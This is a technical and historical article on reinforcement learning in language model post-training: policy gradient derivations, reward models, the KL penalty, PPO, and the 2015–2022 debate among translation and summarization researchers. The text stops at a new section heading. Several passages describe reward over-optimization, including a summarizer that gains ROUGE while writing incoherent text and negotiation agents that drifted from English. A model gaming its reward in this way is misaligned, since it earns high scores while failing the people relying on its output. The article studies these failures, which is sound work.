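# Why language researchers distrusted reinforcement learning, and why it became standard for training language models after pretraining

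## How a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. They first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at answering questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because its training text contained lists of them. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word, followed by reinforcement learning.

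For years, most language researchers thought reinforcement learning was slow, unstable and prone to ruining a working model. It is now a standard stage in training the leading language models. A few properties of the mathematics explain both the distrust and the change of mind, and the most important is how little information a single score carries.

### A target for every token, or one score for the answer

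Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives each next token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and such products get very small very fast. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works out the case of a nine-token sentence under a model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens: about $3 \times 10^{-41}$. So training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes is

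$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term trains the model to predict one token from the words before it. An example answer of 200 tokens supplies 200 targets, and software can compute the exact gradient for each one, which is the direction in which to adjust the parameters.

However, the loss does not account for how much an error matters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example in the data, including the poor ones.

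Reinforcement learning replaces the 200 targets with one number, the reward $r(x, y)$. That number does not show which of the 200 tokens made it high or low, or what a better answer would have looked like. But a reward can be assigned to any answer the model produces, including answers no person wrote, and it can mark an answer as bad, which a set of good examples cannot do. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws much the same contrast between fine-tuning on examples, which works token by token, and the reward, which applies to the whole response and also indicates what to avoid.

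Much of the vocabulary comes from robotics and games. The model is called the policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A textbook policy starts out random and acts in an environment that its own actions keep changing, often collecting rewards along the way. Lambert lists how training a language model differs from this. The policy starts as a capable pretrained model, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, and the only reward arrives when the answer is complete. Researchers can treat either each token or the whole answer as an action, and the derivation below works for both.

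### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average score over all the answers the model might give, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Two things stand in the way of following its gradient directly. The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to list. And the reward may be a person's verdict or the output of some program, so nobody can differentiate it. The second obstacle turns out to be harmless, because $\theta$ appears only in the probabilities:

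$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first needs a trick. To estimate a sum by sampling, each term must carry its own probability as a factor, and here that factor has vanished into a derivative. The chain rule brings it back. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

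This is the log-derivative step, which all policy gradient methods rely on. The right-hand side is an average over the model's answers, so it is easy to estimate. We sample some answers, score them, compute for each the direction that would make it more likely, multiply that direction by the score, and average the results. The samples have to come from the current version of the model, because otherwise the average is over the wrong distribution. Training that meets this requirement is called on-policy.

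The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient here is the supervised fine-tuning gradient with the model's own answer as the example, multiplied by the reward. Patel introduces the method this way, as ordinary likelihood training with a weight on each sample. Every token in the answer gets the same weight, whether or not it helped make the answer good.

The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave it its name and its general form:

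$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. Williams proved that the average update is $\alpha$ times the true gradient of expected reward, whatever the baseline, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer just sampled. The reason takes one line. Probabilities always sum to one, so

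$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline changes how much individual updates vary around their average, without changing the average itself. That variation matters a great deal in practice.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Weight with no baseline | Weight with baseline 1.1 |
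|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | +2 | +0.9 |

The expected reward is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. Without a baseline, all the weights are positive, so whichever answer the model samples becomes more likely. Seven times in ten that is A, which is no better than B and worse than C. The average update is still correct, but only because each draw of C raises its probability enough to offset the small decreases from draws of A and B. With 1.1 subtracted from each reward, a draw of A or B makes that answer slightly less likely, while a draw of C strongly raises C's probability.

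To measure the baseline's benefit, suppose the model has one adjustable score for each of the three answers and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the usual last step of a language model. At a learning rate of 1, C's score rises by an average of 0.09 per draw with or without the baseline, but the standard deviation of the change is 0.57 without it and 0.24 with it. A batch therefore needs about 40 draws without the baseline, or about 7 with it, for its average change to be as large as its standard error.

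The baseline cannot make C appear among the samples, and ten draws miss it about 35% of the time. The problem is far worse with real prompts. If the one excellent answer has a probability of one in ten thousand, a batch of 500 contains it about one time in twenty, and adjusting the rewards cannot help with an answer that the model never samples.

Without a baseline, training can get stuck on an inferior output, which is worse than being slow. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive, and observed that training without a baseline behaves like a random walk biased toward the better output. Any baseline between the two rewards removes the problem in this case, because every update then makes the better output more likely.

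Nobody knows the expected reward in advance, so the baseline has to be an estimate. It can be a running average of past rewards, the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt (the leave-one-out variant of REINFORCE), or the prediction of a second network. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

### A reward made from comparisons

No formula can measure the quality of most answers a language model gives. People can judge it, but not easily on a scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of four answers instead. Later work mostly asks people to choose between two. Training requires far more scores than people could provide by hand, so developers fit a reward model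 to these comparisons and use it to score the answers.

The link between a score and a choice is an old statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The parameters $\phi$ belong to the reward model, which is normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives out a single number. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people actually made:

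$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^+) - r_\phi(x, y^-)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the answer the person chose scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. The arbitrary zero point is a second reason to use a baseline. Adding 10 to every score would not change how well the reward model fits the comparisons, but it would make REINFORCE without a baseline strongly increase the probability of every sampled answer.

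Reinforcement learning using such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. For problems with a definite solution, reinforcement learning can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as one for passing a test or getting the correct final number.

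### The KL penalty

A reward model has learned from a limited sample of text, most of it written by people or by models close to the starting one. Far from that sample its scores mean little. RLHF therefore usually deducts something from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

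The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This gives the KL penalty its name. If an answer has become four times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is $\beta \times 1.39$, and if it has become less likely, it gets a small bonus instead.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, which makes it less likely to settle on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In some experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only the style of a text, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

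How strongly it binds depends on $\beta$. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example with three answers, the probability of C rises from 0.10 to only 0.23 when $\beta = 1$, however long training lasts. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 0.86, and with no penalty it goes to 1. A strong penalty thus protects against a faulty reward, but it also limits how much the model learns from a sound one. This may be why many developers, as Lambert notes, have switched off the penalty when training on verifiable rewards.

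Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the distance near a chosen value.

### Proximal policy optimization

Sampling answers from a large model is expensive, so it is tempting to take several steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

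$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The correction works while the ratio stays near 1. Left to itself, it does not stay there, because the objective goes on rewarding ever larger changes on the strength of the same few samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to take that incentive away. Their method, PPO, maximizes

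$$L_{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ and the clip function cuts off any ratio outside the stated range. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, its gradient stops once the probability falls to 0.08. Updates from other tokens may also move this token's probability the wrong way, say down to 0.05 despite a positive advantage. The minimum in the formula keeps the clip from applying in that case, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. Neither 0.12 nor 0.08 is a hard limit, because all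 tokens share the same parameters and updates from other tokens can move the probability past either value.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Taking several steps per batch without a clip or penalty scored −0.39, worse than random, though the score was negative only because of a disastrous result on one task. With the clip, the scores were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Those policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, so the results show that the danger is real in that setting, but not how large it is for a pretrained language model.

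The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different earlier versions. The clip uses the version that produced the latest batch, a few steps ago, while the penalty in RLHF uses the version from before reinforcement learning began. A policy can therefore stay within the clip's limits at every step and still, after thousands of steps, be very different from the model it started as.

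PPO also changes the baseline. Williams had noted that REINFORCE is especially slow when a long series of actions leads to one reward, because it spreads the credit evenly over all of them. PPO trains a second network, the value function $V_\psi(x, y_{<t})$, to predict from an unfinished answer what the total reward will be. Computing that exactly would mean playing out every possible continuation. The network learns an approximation instead, by minimizing the squared error

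$$L_V(\psi) = \big(V_\psi(x, y_{<t}) - R_t\big)^2,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that the answer went on to collect from that point. In the simplest version the advantage is then $A_t = R_t - V_\psi(x, y_{<t})$.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After "The capital is", the value function predicts 0.7. The model then writes "Sydney", and the prediction drops to 0. With the simple advantage, "Sydney" gets −0.7, but so do the harmless words before it, since they too were followed by a reward of 0 where 0.7 was expected. The penalty on those harmless words cancels out over many samples. Another method is to credit each token with the change in the prediction from the previous token to that one. "The capital is" then gets roughly nothing, and "Sydney" gets the full −0.7. This method is much less noisy, but it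 assigns the wrong credit if the predictions are wrong.

Most implementations of PPO mix the two, in what is called generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_\psi(x, y_{\le t}) - V_\psi(x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$ alone, and the value after the last token is set to zero. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies entirely on the predictions, and with $\lambda = 1$ it equals the simple advantage.

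Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that this method can require up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, its frozen starting version, the reward model and the value function. The value function also needs its own training. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters entirely separate from the policy's because shared updates could partly destroy the pretrained model early in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later relative of PPO, drops the value function and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

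### Four things people call instability

People who call reinforcement learning unstable may mean any of four problems. These problems have different causes, and fixing one may not help with another.

The mildest problem is noisy, slow learning. Each update is mostly noise, though right on average, so updates from two batches drawn for the same prompts can point in opposite directions. Training still works, but it needs many more samples than its users would like. Larger batches or better baselines reduce that number.

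Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs because of small changes in settings or random seeds. If a team repeats a successful run with double the learning rate, or with only a different seed for sampling answers, the model may end no better than it began. Supervised fine-tuning is also somewhat sensitive to these changes, but its training data stay the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, an unlucky early batch changes the policy, which then produces the next batch.

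Collapse happens within a single run. A model comes to answer every request for a poem with the same eight lines, or its text becomes repetitive over a few hundred updates, and further training does not fix it. Recovery is hard because identical samples earn the same reward, so the advantage is zero and the policy gradient does not change the model. Similarly, in the three-answer example, once A has a probability of 0.9999, the model almost never samples C and so almost never receives the higher reward that would make C more likely.

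Over-optimization differs from the other problems because it can occur even when the algorithm works perfectly. The measured reward rises while the true quality falls. Patel imagines a reward model that has only ever compared good answers with one another and has learned to tell them apart by their formatting. A policy trained against it drifts toward well-formatted nonsense, and less noise in the gradient would only get it there sooner. Every seed may produce the same result, and the reward curve looks healthy throughout, so only a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, reveals the fault.

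## The case against reinforcement learning in language research, 2015 to 2022

Language researchers took up reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s because they saw two faults in supervised training. They were working on translation, summarization and image captioning, mostly with recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called one of the faults exposure bias. During supervised training, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. When it writes on its own, it predicts each word from the words it has already produced, some of which are wrong. It hasn't been trained to continue from mistakes, so errors accumulate as the text gets longer.

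The other fault was that researchers trained models on one objective and evaluated them on another. They judged translations by BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, and summaries by ROUGE, a similar count of how much of the reference the output covers. Because both metrics count whole words, a tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves the output and its score unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. The policy gradient avoids both faults because it trains on the model's own outputs and does not require differentiating the reward.

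A simpler fix for exposure bias was to feed the model some of its own words during supervised training while keeping the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the reference, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

Some researchers also hoped to train systems on users' feedback. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) noted in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that users can rate a translation quickly and roughly, while reference translations are expensive. Their policy gradient method improved a translation system even when the simulated ratings were coarse, skewed and noisy. The idea was attractive, and the sceptics' case against it rests mostly on practical results.

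### Rewards that needed a supervised start

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and a model that starts with random parameters will almost never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, so their method, MIXER, begins with supervised training. On one of their datasets, this lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, from close to 10,000 to about 50.

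MIXER then shifts gradually from the supervised loss to the reward. At first, the model is trained with the supervised loss on all but the last two or three words of each sentence, and with REINFORCE on those. After some passes through the data, REINFORCE is extended to another two or three words, and so on back to the beginning of the sentence. Mixing the two losses without this gradual shift also failed to get training started.

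Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE on headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. But when the headline model was trained on ROUGE, its BLEU score was 5.8, below the purely supervised model's 8.2. Training on BLEU instead gave a BLEU score of 9.3. The drop should have worried people more than it did, because if a gain on one word-overlap score can come with a loss on another, it is hard to say that the headlines got better.

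### Higher scores, no better text

Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google tested this on a much larger system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They trained a translation model on reference translations until it stopped improving, then trained it further to increase a reward. BLEU is poorly suited to scoring single sentences, so they used a similar metric as the reward. They subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations from each sample's reward as a baseline, and kept a small amount of the supervised loss for stability.

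Refinement with reinforcement learning raised the English-to-French BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. The English-to-German score barely changed on the test set (24.67 before, 24.60 after), despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. The researchers then combined the eight French models into one system, which scored 40.35 without the refinement and 41.16 with it. They also asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6, and the average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

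Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people mean by quality. The ratings did distinguish the new system from the older phrase-based one, which scored 3.87, and from human translators, who scored 4.82. The team did not settle on a reason, but left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on Google's production data.

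Researchers could also get part of the same gain without further training, by adjusting the search for the best translation. Correcting for length and penalizing untranslated source words raised the supervised model's BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 31.4, but the refined model's only from 32.0 to 32.2. The advantage of reinforcement learning thus shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8 once both models had a well-tuned search. The refinement took about three days, on top of six days on 96 graphics processors for the basic model.

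Training on a reward had brought no improvement that people could see at Google, and at the software company Salesforce it made the output visibly worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) started with a supervised summarizer of news articles and trained one version further on ROUGE alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE and the supervised loss. Five people then rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

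| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then reward and supervised loss | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, starts with two good sentences and then becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE, against 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. This is a clear example of over-optimization. The model could write readable English before reward training but lost that ability during it, because ROUGE measures word overlap and hardly measures grammar. With a different version of ROUGE as the reward, the model failed in another way, writing summaries that ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

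Paulus and colleagues read their results as favourable to reinforcement learning, with some justification, since raters liked the mixed model best. But their abstract is a little generous. It reports a score of 41.16 for "our model", which belongs to the version trained on reward alone, while the better human ratings belong to the mixed one. They explained the mixed model's success by arguing that the supervised loss is in effect a language model, which is a better guide to readability than ROUGE. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later supported this by showing, with the same human ratings, that a language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, though it tracked relevance less well.

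Another way around the problem was to limit the role of reinforcement learning, as the mixed loss did. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), reinforcement learning only chose which sentences of an article to rewrite, so that the reward would not affect the wording. Raters found these summaries more readable and more relevant than those of an earlier supervised system.

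### The agents that stopped speaking English

Word overlap is a poor reward, so perhaps reinforcement learning would have worked better with a better one. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a task with a clear reward. Two agents had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls by chatting. Each agent had its own private values for the items, and its reward was the total value of the items it got, out of 10, or zero if there was no deal. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised against each other.

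When the researchers updated both agents, the dialogue diverged from human language. The reward did not require English, and any code that both agents could use would earn the same points. So the researchers froze one agent as a copy of the supervised model and trained only the other. That agent received one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning beat its frozen simulated partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The supervised agent lost to people by a wider margin, 4.7 to 5.8, but scored more points itself. The reinforcement learning agent bargained harder and got slightly more from the deals it closed, but it reached a deal in only 67% of its negotiations with people, compared with 77% for the supervised agent. People tended to walk away when an agent kept repeating a demand,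 whereas the simulated partner tended to give in.

Lewis and colleagues also tried planning, in which the agent simulated how the conversation might continue before each message and chose the message with the best expected result. The supervised agent with planning averaged 5.2 points against people, the highest of the four agents they tested. Adding reinforcement learning to the planner lowered this to 4.6, but it also lowered the human partners' average to 4.2. The paper presents reward as better than imitation, which was true of points relative to the opponent but not of the agent's own score.

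### Doubts from robotics and games

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning researchers had begun to question their own results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with popular policy gradient methods and varied details that papers often left out. On a one-legged hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one, all else equal. With the same network design, three public implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on a running robot, so readers could not predict the score from the algorithm's name alone.

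The best-known experiment by Henderson and colleagues varied only the random seed. They ran TRPO ten times on the running robot, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, a gap at least that large would have a probability of only 0.0016 if both groups came from the same distribution. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) observes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had Henderson and colleagues themselves. Much of the published progress could therefore have been luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide that runs up to present reasoning models, still warns against treating one lucky seed as evidence.

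Irpan, a robotics researcher, described the wider frustration in a widely read essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan told them it could not, and thought this was right at least 70% of the time. One complaint was that training required too much data. The best method then available for Atari games needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to reach human level at games that people pick up in minutes. If a simulator was available, planning with it often beat a trained policy.

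Rewards were another difficulty, and Irpan used the garbled Formula 1 summary as an example. But Irpan thought that clever exploitation of a bad reward was the exception. More often, a policy settled on mediocre behavior that earned a little reward. One simulated robot learned to travel on its back, probably because falling forward had increased its reward early in training and every later improvement built on that.

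Most of this evidence came from small networks trained from scratch, so it does not transfer directly to a model that can already write. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems Irpan described. Still, a translation researcher in 2018 had good reason to hesitate, because supervised training was dependable and the people who knew reinforcement learning best were advising against it.

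### Did the reward do anything?

The papers so far question whether the rewards were good. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised the more damaging possibility that the reward was hardly affecting the model. They argued that even the gains in BLEU might have come from something else.

One argument against using reinforcement learning on a pretrained translation model was that it seldom samples a correct token with low probability. At each step the model spreads probability over tens of thousands of tokens, but most of it goes to a few. Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the model, so it mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely.

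The arithmetic is simple when each token $i$ has its own adjustable score $\theta_i$ and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. The average REINFORCE update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_i] = \alpha\, \pi_i\, (r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the token's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward over all tokens. The factor $\pi_i$ is the trouble. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the right token has a probability of 0.02 and a reward of 2, and the average reward is 0.9. At a learning rate of 1, the top token's score rises by 0.05 per step and the right token's by 0.022. The worse token pulls further ahead, although its reward is only half as large. A baseline does not help with this, since it leaves the average update unchanged.

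Choshen and colleagues simulated the last layer of a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens to find out how long the right token would need to catch up. They took the starting scores from a real Transformer, the kind of network that had by then replaced recurrent ones. The target token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that initially ranked highest received 1, and the rest received 0. This is easier than real translation, where the reward is noisy and arrives only at the end of the sentence. The learning rate of 0.1 was also favorable, since common rates in translation were around 0.0001. They used it because no smaller rate produced any improvement.

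They ran this 100 times. When the target started in second place, it became the most probable token within 100,000 steps. When it started third or fourth, it did not. When it started lower than fourth, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps, their rough estimate of how long real training runs. In their actual translation model, the correct token was already in first place about two thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases, it was in fourth place or lower, where the simulation predicted no progress.

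The researchers acknowledged that their simulation left out parameter sharing. Each simulated distribution had its own parameters, whereas a real network uses the same parameters in all contexts, so what it learns from one sentence can change its predictions for another. Sharing could help the right token rise in contexts where the model never samples it, or it could do harm, and the simulation doesn't show which. The argument also depends on good tokens having low ranks to begin with, so it gets weaker as pretrained models get stronger.

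The experiment on a full translation system therefore matters more. Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer on reference translations, then refined it with a reward based on BLEU. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, a small but consistent gain. When they repeated the refinement with a reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward carries no information about quality, and its average gradient is zero. Choshen and colleagues suspected that the model improved anyway because of what they called the peakiness effect. Each update without a baseline makes the sampled token more likely, and the sampled token is usually one that was already likely. The random changes to the scores average out to zero, but they still change the shape of the distribution.

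The three answers in the previous section's table, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, show how this works. Suppose each earns a reward of 1, with no baseline and a learning rate of 1. Seven times in ten, the model samples A, which raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.79. Sampling B lowers it to 0.39, and sampling C lowers it to 0.46. The average change in each score is zero, but the average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.80 to 0.75 in one step. In the simulation with 30,715 tokens, one step with a constant reward also lowered the entropy, from 2.9 to 2.85 on average. In the full translation system, training with the BLEU reward lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82.

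A more peaked distribution may improve BLEU on its own. Choshen and colleagues cite work on text generators by Caccia and colleagues, where sharpening the output distribution gave gains similar to those of a more complex training method that used a second network as judge. They also had two other hints. After training, the correct token ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change at lower ranks. When they subtracted a baseline from the reward to bring its average to zero, which should have sped up learning, the model stopped learning.

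Choshen and colleagues wrote that there was room to suspect that peakiness caused the gain, but I don't think their experiment proves it. They did show that a gain of 0.4 BLEU is not evidence that a model has learned from its reward. Earlier papers had rarely checked this with a constant-reward control. Such a run costs as much as the experiment itself, and until 2019 it would have seemed a strange thing to spend money on.

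Choshen and colleagues also examined minimum risk training, a popular alternative to REINFORCE in translation. It samples several translations of a sentence, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and raises the average reward under those rescaled probabilities. Raising one translation's rescaled probability therefore always lowers the total for the others. They proved that this method does not maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, which has three possible outputs and one parameter, the expected reward peaks at 0.5625 when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295, where the expected reward is slightly lower, at 0.5605. In the simulation, minimum risk training had much the same trouble as REINFORCE with targets that initially ranked third or lower.

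### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, thought that the constant-reward result had a simpler explanation. Choshen and colleagues had refined their model on the same data it had already learned from, so the reward had little left to teach. Kiegeland and Kreutzer compared two cases. In one, they trained a model on a German–English collection of talks and then refined it on the same talks. In the other, the model had learned from a different collection of translated text and had to adapt to the talks. They ran each refinement three times. These are the average BLEU scores on the talks, using a search that keeps five candidate translations at a time:

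| Training | Model already trained on talks | Model trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Best policy gradient variant | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

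On familiar data, the largest gain was about half a BLEU point, in line with what Choshen and colleagues had found. It was about one point when the model took the most likely token at each step instead of searching. On unfamiliar data, policy gradient methods gained up to 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7. The constant reward made translations of unfamiliar data worse with the same settings as the other runs, and gained only 0.09 points with a tenth of the learning rate.

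This is strong evidence against peakiness as a general explanation. On unfamiliar data, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method tested, but BLEU did not improve. The gains also could not have come from just seeing new German sentences, because training the model on its own translations of those sentences did not help.

BLEU is never negative, so the plain policy gradient reinforced even bad translations. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline raised scores by almost two BLEU points on unfamiliar data. Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence, which has a similar effect. This method did best despite its biased gradient, which counts slightly against the theoretical objection.

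Kiegeland and Kreutzer were less convincing on whether reward can lift a correct token that the model ranks very low. They tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens appear more often. On familiar data, this moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks but did not raise BLEU compared with ordinary sampling. On unfamiliar data, the higher temperature lowered BLEU by about a point, while a lower temperature, which means less exploration, raised it by more than a point.

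Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agreed with the sceptics that all these methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn any reward. In their results, ordinary supervised training on the reference translations still beat training with every kind of reward. The rewards came from comparing outputs with those same references, so anyone who had the references would have done better to imitate them. They replied that the experiment stood in for situations where people can score translations but nobody has written reference translations.

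The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues showed that a model can make a small gain on familiar data even when the reward carries no information. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a translation model can learn a good deal from a reward when it has something to learn. But their results do conflict in one case. Training with a constant reward on familiar data gained 0.41 points in the earlier paper and 0.01 in the later one. The models, data and settings all differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

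### Is reinforcement learning for language at all?

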